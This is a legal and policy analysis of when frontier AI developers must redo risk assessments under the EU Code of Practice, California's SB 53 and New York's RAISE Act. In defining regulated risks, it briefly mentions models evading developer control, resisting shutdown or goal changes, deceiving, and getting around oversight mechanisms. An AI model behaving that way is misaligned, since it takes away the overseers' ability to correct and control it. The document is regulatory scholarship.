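# When developers must redo frontier AI risk assessments under the EU Code of Practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

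## The three regimes and whom they bind

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before releasing one, a developer usually carries out a risk assessment. Its staff, often with outside testers, measure what the model can do, consider whether someone could use it to build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Three sets of rules now govern these assessments. The European Union has its AI Act and an accompanying code of practice, which many large developers have signed. The other two are US state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. All three cover assessment before release, but they are harder to interpret on reassessment,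 which means repeating all or part of the assessment, and on its triggers, the events or findings that oblige a developer to reassess. The hardest case to interpret is detected misuse, where a developer finds that people have used its model for harm or tried to.

A risk assessment describes a model as it was when tested, in the setting the testers had in mind. Suppose a developer tests a model as a text-only chatbot and finds that it can describe a cyberattack but cannot carry one out. Four months after release, the developer connects the model to a web browser and lets it run programs. The finding no longer fits the product customers are using, even though nobody has retrained the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists access to additional tools among the grounds for updating a report on a model's risks, along with further training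 and an increase in the computing power the model uses when it answers.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act binds providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), unless the provider shows otherwise. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the rules apply to anyone who offers such a model in the EU, wherever they are headquartered.

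The duties took effect in stages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so in late 2026 a widely used older model may not yet be subject to all the duties.

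Article 55 is short and general, so most of the detail about when to reassess comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, deals with severe risks, and "the Code" below means that chapter. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it ("signatories") commit to following it and can then use it to show that they comply with Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this gives them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance.

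A developer that declines to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55 and must show compliance by other adequate means. The Code (Samwald et al.) states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could in principle follow every measure and still be in breach. The practical difference is that a signatory has undertaken to act on a written list of grounds for reassessment, while a non-signatory has a general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk and must work out for itself, or argue with the regulator about, when that duty requires reassessment.

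Kroet (2025) reported that the first list of signatories had about 26 companies. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant one here. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign, and neither Meta nor the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek appear on the 2026 list. But many of the signatories are small firms whose models are far from the frontier, and the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers that Article 55 covers.

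The body that receives documents under the Code is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### California and New York

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

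The computing total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. A base model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is outside the statute, but if the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model.

In practice, nearly every provision of the two American statutes that could require a developer to assess a model twice applies only to large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold. A start-up below the threshold that trains a frontier model on investors' money must publish some basic facts about it, report the most serious incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a document on how it assesses such risk or summarise any assessment for the public.

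New York reached almost the same rules through a longer process. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 in the version that the legislature had passed in June (the "2025 text"), and negotiated with lawmakers for a follow-up bill to change it, known in New York as a chapter amendment. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment in January, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole article that the 2025 text had created and replaces it with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Commentary on the RAISE Act from before spring 2026 may therefore describe provisions that no longer exist.

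Most of the new article is California's wording. The two thresholds are the same, and so are the definitions of catastrophic risk and of the incidents that developers must report, down to the order of the clauses. The list of ten subjects that a large developer's standing safety document must cover matches California's item by item. An argument about what SB 53 requires will therefore usually hold for New York as well, and it is the remaining differences that need watching:

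- California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects; New York requires one "in detail" of how it "handles" them.
- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California.
- New York covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited colleges doing academic research.
- Large developers must file a statement of identity and ownership with New York and renew it every two years. SB 53 has no such filing, but it does protect employees who report dangers, which the RAISE Act does not.
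- New York gives its regulator power to make rules.

The last of these could matter most over time. The regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information that follows an incident. This power covers what developers disclose, and it is less clear that it would extend to ordering a new assessment.

In California the documents go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. In New York they go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers.

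### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The European and American rules protect against slightly different risks, which affects what a developer has to look for when it reassesses.

Systemic risk, in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, has three elements. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the reach of the models or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the effects must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, that is, through the many businesses and products that build on the model. There is no count of deaths or dollars. Samwald and colleagues make the definition workable by naming four risks that every signatory has to consider:

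1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
2. loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
3. cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, drawing on a longer list of examples that includes major accidents and threats to democratic processes.

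Catastrophic risk, the term in both American statutes, is narrower and more exact. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of three things:

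1. give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or that, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to that harm. They also do not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

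A criminal group might use a model to attack hospitals, choosing the targets itself, having the model write the malicious code, and approving each step. For a signatory to the Code, this is evidence about cyber offence, since that risk includes making attacks much easier for malicious people, whether or not they supervise the model. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the same conduct probably falls outside the second item on the list, however great the damage, because people are supervising the model throughout. If the group instead gives an AI agent a list of hospitals and leaves it to work alone, the conduct may well be covered. Neither statute defines "meaningful" supervision, and much real misuse falls between these two cases. For weapons, the American definition clearly covers misuse, because it is based on the model's assistance to people.

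The statutes' opening findings also differ slightly. The California Legislature attributes catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions". New York's corresponding finding refers only to capabilities that could pose such risks, without mentioning malicious use. Findings create no duties, but courts consult them when the operative words are unclear. California's statute also includes an instruction to construe it liberally.

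### The documents

Developers meet many of their obligations under the three regimes by producing documents. Under each regime, one of these is a framework, a standing document that describes how the developer assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. The American statutes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require a large developer to publish its framework and comply with it, which makes the company's own commitments legally binding.

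Reports on individual models differ more. The Code's Model Report is a confidential document for the AI Office that sets out a model's systemic risks and the reasons for considering them acceptable. The American transparency report is public and much less detailed. Every frontier developer must provide information such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and may put all this in the "system card" that companies commonly publish with a new model.

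| Document | The Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | To the AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of internal approval | On the large developer's website |
| Report on one model | Model Report, to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market | Transparency report, on the developer's website before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
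| Incident report | To the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | To the state office |
| Summary of internal-use risk | No separate document | From large developers to the state office, every three months unless another schedule applies |

The summary of internal-use risk covers dangers from the company's own use of a model, such as the model getting around oversight mechanisms. It is confidential in both states. California lets the developer specify a different timetable, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

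### Pending changes in Washington and Brussels

A federal statute could displace both state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a September Senate draft went further, combining an override of state AI laws with a federal power to block unsafe models. None of these had become law by early December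 2026, so both state laws stand as written. Any bill still pending when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse. Illinois has also taken up a frontier-AI measure, SB 315.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. Its main effect on the AI Act is to delay the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which are a separate category from general-purpose models. One of those rules requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. It was originally due to apply from August 2026 but now applies from 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled.

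## What has to be redone: the assessment, the framework or the report

If attackers use a released model to shut down a hospital's computers and the developer finds out, the developer may have to do up to four things: report the event to the authorities, retest the model and decide again whether its risks are acceptable, correct the document in which it described those risks, and review the framework under which it released the model. Only the retesting and the new decision are reassessment, though people often call all four "updating the risk assessment". A developer can do the other three without retesting the model.

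The Code links the duties to redo the assessment, the framework and the report, so one usually triggers another. SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep them separate, and it is doubtful whether either statute directly requires developers to reassess a model once it is on the market.

| Duty | The Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess a model | Continuous lighter checks, and a full assessment when the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold (Measures 1.2 and 7.6) | No express duty after release |
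| Review the framework | On certain grounds, and at least every 12 months (Measure 1.3) | At least once a year |
| Update the report on a model | On the same grounds as a full assessment, and based on its results (Measure 7.6) | New transparency report for a new or substantially modified model |
| Report an incident | Serious incidents (Commitment 9) | Critical safety incidents |

### Continuous checks and the full assessment

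The Code is based on Article 55 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret as requiring continuous risk assessment over a model's whole lifecycle. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes all the provider's later development of the model, before and after release. A provider may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Even a developer that has not signed the Code therefore cannot safely assume that assessment ends at release.

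Measure 1.2 of the Code turns this general duty into two levels of work for signatories. The lower level is continuous. Signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their frameworks. These points can be based on, for example, the time elapsed, the computing power used in training, who has access to the model, or which tools it can use. After release, signatories also monitor the model and take account of information about serious incidents.

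METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has written a sample framework for developers to adapt. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) calls for lighter evaluations at each doubling of effective computing power, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools, among other points. It describes them as checks "during development", but Measure 1.2 covers the entire lifecycle, so a signatory that copied the sample word for word would probably need to add some evaluation points after release.

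The signatory must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one, depending on what the lighter checks, monitoring and incident information show. The Code sets no score at which this happens. Suppose an automated weekly test shows a model refusing fewer requests for malicious code than a month earlier. The developer might look more closely, find that the test had miscounted harmless requests, and stop there. If the closer look confirmed the drop, the developer would have to assess the model further.

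The full assessment has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks, including the four that every signatory must consider, and develop scenarios for each.
2. Analyse each risk by gathering evidence, evaluating the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable under the criteria in the framework, with a safety margin.
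4. If the risks are not acceptable, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

A full assessment is much more demanding than the lighter checks. Its evaluations must be scientifically rigorous and use state-of-the-art methods to bring out everything the model can do. In most cases, developers must also involve independent outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a full assessment that needs new tests will often take a month or more.

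Signatories must complete a full assessment before they place a model on the market, and again whenever the conditions in the first or third paragraph of Measure 7.6 are met. The first paragraph contains the Code's general test for reassessment, and the third contains a six-month schedule for each signatory's most capable models. The general test is easy to overlook because Measure 7.6 is titled "Model Report updates". The updated report must rest on the results of a full assessment, so a signatory cannot comply by editing the old text.

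Summaries of the Code tend to omit cases in which circumstances change around a model without any decision by its developer. For example, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the full process as one that providers carry out at major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update.

A "full" assessment must include all four steps, but the developer does not have to rerun every test. Measure 1.2 lets signatories reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Suppose outsiders publish a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The developer has to test those safeguards again and revise its estimate of the cyber risk. If the same safeguards also protect against misuse in biology, it has to revise its estimate of that risk too. Tests of what the model can do with its safeguards switched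 off may still hold, because the model has not changed. The decision on acceptability is the hardest part to reuse, since it covers the overall risk and must account for everything the developer has learned.

Reuse saves a lot of work, but it leaves the developer to judge which parts are still valid. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office on request.

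### When the justification "has been materially undermined"

Under the general test in Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report, and so reassess the model, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the model's systemic risks "has been materially undermined". The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

1. A condition that the signatory named in advance as one that would void the justification has come about.
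2. The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) have changed or will change materially.
3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
4. Serious incidents or near misses have occurred that involve the model or a similar model.
5. Developments have materially undermined the external validity of the evaluations (how well their results predict behaviour outside the test), have materially improved evaluation methods, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

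The need to reassess depends on the state of the justification for accepting the risk, not on the level of risk. If a developer discovers that the answers to its main biology test had leaked into the training data, the model is no more dangerous than before. But the low score was a reason for accepting the risk, and it no longer counts for much, so the developer has to reassess. By contrast, a developer might predict in its Model Report that fraudsters will use the model to write some of their emails, and explain why this does not create an unacceptable systemic risk. Evidence that fraudsters are doing so on the predicted scale does not weaken that justification.

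"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than proof. A signatory cannot avoid having grounds by not looking for them, because Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release, partly to find out whether an update is necessary. The word "materially" limits the duty to update. The justification already includes a safety margin for such things as improved capabilities and circumvented safeguards, and a small surprise may fall within that margin.

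The text does not settle whether each example is enough by itself to give the signatory grounds to update. Read literally, it is, because the listed events are examples of "such grounds". Measure 1.3, on frameworks, supports this reading. It also lists serious incidents and near misses, but only those likely to indicate that a model's risks are not acceptable. Measure 7.6 has no such qualification, although the same drafters wrote both.

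The literal reading is the better one because signatories may reuse earlier work, which removes most of the hardship. The objections to it are that it could require a signatory to carry out a full assessment after one serious injury involving another company's similar model, and that the Code's recitals call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. But in such a case the signatory goes through the four steps, may find that nearly all of its earlier work still holds, and records why.

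The first example on the list depends on what the signatory wrote in its Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires each Model Report to contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer might rely on a filter that blocks nearly all requests for help with nerve agents, and state that its justification would no longer hold if a public technique regularly got past the filter. If someone publishes such a technique, the developer has little room to argue that the justification still holds, because it has already conceded the point.

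A developer therefore has some incentive to name vague or remote conditions, but the benefit of doing so is limited. The conditions must include those that are reasonably foreseeable, so leaving out an obvious one fails to follow Measure 7.2, and the AI Office reads the report. The general test also applies whether or not the signatory foresaw the problem.

The time allowed depends on the cause. If the signatory is deliberately changing the model, it must finish both the full assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. Otherwise it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds, which the Code doesn't define in days. Since the Code treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, a month or two is very likely reasonable where new tests are necessary. Six months would be hard to defend for a leading model, which normally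 needs a new report every six months anyway.

The company must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it internally. It may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly supplies an interim report containing the justification. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promised signatories leniency on incomplete implementation in the first year. That year is over, and the Commission can now fine providers that do not meet their obligations under the Act.

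The Code does not expressly require a signatory to withdraw a model while reassessing it. Measure 4.2 allows signatories to keep a model on the market only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. When grounds for reassessment appear, the earlier determination still exists, though the reasoning behind it is in doubt. If the signatory concludes that the risks are unacceptable, or foresees that they soon will be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before proceeding.

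An appendix contains another duty to reassess. A signatory can omit parts of the work on a new model by showing that it is at least about as safe as a "safe reference model", usually one that has already been fully assessed. If the reference model loses that status, for instance because there are now reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it left out. The signatory may therefore have to do more work on the newer model even if it has learned nothing new about that model.

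### Reviewing the framework

Measure 1.3 deals with the framework, and a signatory can fulfil it without evaluating any model. In the review, the signatory considers whether its procedures are appropriate for its models' risks, both now and as it expects to develop and use those models over the next 12 months. It also checks whether its staff have followed the procedures, lists any failures and the reasons for them, and plans remedies where it sees a risk of further failures.

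The general test for reviewing the framework resembles the one for models in Measure 7.6. A signatory reviews the framework every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". One of the Code's examples is a material change in the risks of at least one model, such as safeguards becoming much less effective. Measure 7.6 does not mention weakened safeguards, so under that measure they count only if they meet the general test or the signatory has named them as a voiding condition.

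The same event can therefore trigger both duties or only one. If a company realises that its framework defines no level of cyber capability above the one its next model will reach, it has to revise the framework, but its assessment of the model already on sale may still be sound. A company that connects a released model to new tools may have to reassess that model without changing its framework.

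### Whether the American statutes require reassessment

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain several recurring duties, and it is natural to assume that one of them requires developers to look again at models already in use. The argument that none does, at least directly, runs as follows:

1. A transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.
2. The yearly review concerns the framework.
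3. After a critical safety incident, the developer's duty is to report it.
4. The summary of internal-use risk covers assessments that the developer has already made.
5. No other provision of either statute requires a new assessment.
6. A developer that has released a model and not modified it therefore has no direct statutory duty to assess it again.

**Transparency reports.** Both statutes require a report when a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which a developer does whenever it takes on a customer. But a model that has been on sale for five months does not become new when another customer buys access, so that sale alone does not require another report.

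A better reply relies on the list of topics the framework must cover, which *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shares with California's statute. A large developer must describe how it reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model", and this wording does not limit the requirement to new models. If a company first offers a model to a few hundred vetted customers and opens it to everyone six months later, that looks like a second decision to deploy. But the framework only has to cover reviewing the assessments, so a developer could read the old results and conclude that they still hold without running any new tests.

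The statutes are hardly more direct about the first assessment. The report summarises assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, and Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that SB 53 neither defines an adequate assessment nor prescribes any tests. Because the statute leaves the first assessment to the developer's own procedures, a direct duty to repeat it would be odd.

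**The yearly review.** Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". The law requires a review of the framework, which it defines as a set of documented protocols. A careful reviewer would also look at how the released models have behaved, because nobody can tell whether safety procedures work without doing so. But complaints, monitoring data and incident records may be enough for this, without a new risk assessment.

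The reply is weaker in New York because of the law's drafting history. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required the annual review "to account for any changes to the capabilities of their frontier models". The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's wording, which does not mention capabilities.

**Incident reports.** Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, an initial report must state the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, briefly what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Neither statute requires the developer to explain the cause or consider whether its earlier assessment was wrong. Both require the developer's framework to cover "identifying and responding to" incidents, which can fairly be read to require more than filling in a form, but the developer decides how to respond.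 The Code does require signatories to investigate causes to inform risk assessment.

**Internal-use summaries.** The fourth premise is the weakest. The quarterly summary that large developers send to the state covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Taken literally, this means that a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. But the quarterly deadline suggests that the legislature expected more than one assessment per model, and the framework must also describe how the developer assesses this risk.

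So one can reasonably argue that the statutes presuppose repeated assessment of internal use. That could include internal use of released models, because AI companies generally use their own products. But such an assessment would not need to consider what customers or criminals do with the model outside the company.

The penalty clauses are good evidence for the fifth premise. In both California and New York, a large developer is liable for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The clauses do not list failing to assess a model. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate bill sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

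The ban on false statements comes closest to filling the gap. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a company might report at release that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons, then receive strong evidence to the contrary. If it repeats the claim to customers or legislators without checking, it will struggle to rely on that exception. But it can also comply by not repeating the claim. It is unclear whether leaving the old report on a website counts as "making" the statement again.

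A broader reply starts from the definition of a framework, which consists of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks and has to apply to the developer's frontier models, including those already released. A company that never looks at a model again is arguably not managing its risks. California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally gives this reply some support. But courts must do so to achieve the statute's purposes, and the California Legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency". It added in the same sentence that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care", which suggests it expected care from developers but was legislating mainly for disclosure. New York's findings contain nearly identical language, and its bill has no liberal-construction clause.

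Lawmakers in both states had considered bills that went further. New York's 2025 text prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined "deploy" to include using the model. Because use continues after release, the ban arguably still applied then, and a developer with new evidence of danger would have had to work out whether it could lawfully keep deploying the model. The 2026 amendment removed the ban. In California, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from using or providing a model if they found unreasonable risks of critical harm. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, it would also have required them to re-evaluate their policies, protections and procedures every year. Courts may give little weight to SB 1047 because it was a different bill and it failed,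 but New York's change is harder to dismiss because the legislature repealed the prohibition and replaced it with a disclosure law.

Neither state therefore imposes the duty directly, but both statutes leave other law intact, so a court hearing a negligence claim could still consider whether a developer should have retested its model. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and argues that even a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed model has no duty under SB 53 to mitigate it. The statute itself indeed contains no such requirement, but the framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations in response to its assessments, and the developer's commitments in it are binding. A company that has promised in its framework to retest or restrict a released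 model must therefore do so.

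## Changes to the model

After releasing a model, developers continue to train it, connect it to new tools, rewrite its standing instructions and adjust the filters around it, sometimes several times a month. Because developers plan these changes, they can reassess the model before any customer uses the new version. The Code requires them to do so if the change is material. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a new transparency report if the change is substantial, and leave large developers to explain how they decide whether it is.

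### Material change under the Code

One of the Code's grounds for reassessment is a material change in a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. Samwald and colleagues give the examples of further post-training (training after the large initial run), additional tools, and more inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering).

An appendix to the Code gives examples of each term. Capabilities include offensive cyber skills, planning over long periods and operating a computer. Propensities include tendencies to deceive, to discriminate or to resist attempts to change the model's goals. Affordances and related sources of risk include the tools and computing power available to the model and how much human oversight it has. A model can therefore change materially even if its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

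The Code does not define "materially", so whether a change requires a new assessment depends largely on what the last one covered. Signatories must test a model with tools and software that match its expected use, including planned integrations. If a developer tests a model with a web browser in March and switches the browser on for customers in June, the March results already cover the June product, but they would not if the developer had tested the model only as a plain chatbot. Developers can therefore choose between assessing broadly at the start and reassessing more often. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) identifies the same choice for makers of high-risk AI systems.

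Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, offers some help with changes that the developer did not test in advance. According to Schnurr, the questions to ask about a software update under this guidance are whether it opens new routes of attack, makes new attack scenarios possible, or alters the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The AI Office does not have to use these questions for AI models, but they suit the Code because its signatories also work from risk scenarios and estimates of probability and severity.

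A developer must redo the assessment before releasing a deliberate material change, which may delay the release by weeks. It can release a minor correction the same day. A signatory to the EU Code does not need the AI Office's approval to release a material change, and the Office may receive the updated report only after the release.

Partial releases are harder to classify. Developers often give a random selection of users an updated model to compare it with the current one, or offer "private previews" to chosen business customers. The AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr finds no regulated route for such tests of general-purpose models, though one exists for high-risk systems. The Act's definition of making a model available on the market, quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, includes supplying it free of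 charge in the course of a commercial activity. A trial that gives 1% of ordinary European customers a materially changed model probably meets that definition, so the developer should finish the assessment first. The American statutes are more lenient, because "deploy" does not include giving third parties access primarily to develop or evaluate the model.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

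To treat a new model as a "similarly safe or safer model", a signatory compares it with a safe reference model and must meet three conditions for each systemic risk:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, it does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for how the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
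3. It knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

For these comparisons, the Code treats each version of a model as a separate model, so an updated version can qualify for the exemption by comparison with its predecessor. The exemption suits a smaller, cheaper version that a developer has trained to imitate a larger one. An update that the developer advertises as its most capable yet will usually fail the second condition. Because the conditions apply to each risk separately, a version with extra training in programming might qualify for biological risk but not for cyber risk.

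A signatory that meets the exemption's conditions does not have to use independent outside evaluators, publish a summary of its Model Report or make the six-monthly update. It must still complete a full assessment before it first places a model on the market, and reassess after a material change. But a version that meets the third condition will rarely undermine the reasons for accepting the risk.

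A reference model does not need to have been assessed under the Code. Signatories can use any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as they have enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This loophole matters less each month because few new frontier models would score as low as one from early 2025.

### Substantially modified versions in California and New York

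Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the trigger is deploying "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Neither act defines this phrase. Instead, a large developer must explain in its framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", and New York requires it to do so in detail. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold needs no framework, so it doesn't have to disclose its criterion.

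A new transparency report does not necessarily require new tests. If a large developer's framework allows a new version to rely on the original model's results, the developer can apparently just summarise those results again.

A developer has limited freedom to decide which modifications are substantial. The statutes require it to describe how it decides, but they do not make the result conclusive, so a state attorney general could argue that a modification was substantial even though the company's own criterion classed it as minor. The required contents of the report give that argument some support. They include the model's output modalities, intended uses, restrictions on use and, for large developers, catastrophic risks. There is a good argument that a change is substantial if it makes the published account of these seriously out of date.

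It is less clear whether the developer has to alter the model's weights. The statutes refer to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" when setting the computing threshold, and both named examples are forms of training. But the statutes define an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include tools and other software around the weights.

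*More on SB 53*, an essay written before the bill became law, says the rule clearly covers a developer that changes its own model, but that it is unclear whether the rule covers changes by unaffiliated companies. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes a model whose weights anyone can download, then sells the result. The original developer has not deployed that version, and the small firm probably isn't a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the firm itself has used or intends to use. On that reading, neither company has to publish a report.

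### Related tests in the AI Act

EU law has two other tests that are easy to confuse with these. One concerns AI systems, meaning products built on models, and the other determines which company is responsible for a model.

| Test | Applies to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Material change (the Code) | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Full assessment and updated Model Report |
| Substantially modified version (SB 53 and the RAISE Act) | A frontier model that its developer deploys | New transparency report |
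| Substantial modification (AI Act) | A high-risk AI system, such as recruitment software | New conformity assessment |
| One-third compute criterion (Commission guidelines) | A model that another company modifies | That company becomes a provider with its own duties |

A conformity assessment shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats the modified system as a new one that needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging a change.

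A provider of a high-risk system can keep a change outside this definition by planning for it in the first assessment. The Code has no equivalent rule. A signatory must describe in its Model Report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, but describing a change does not excuse the signatory from reassessing the model when it makes that change.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider's own changes to a model never create a new model, because they all belong to the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, confirms that the compute criterion applies only to changes made by other companies. A developer could therefore sell three products under different names that are legally a single model. The duty to assess a model before placing it on the market would apply to the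 first product, and the rules on material change would cover the other two. A model already on the market before August 2025 also seems to keep its later compliance deadline of August 2027, even if its provider has updated it since.

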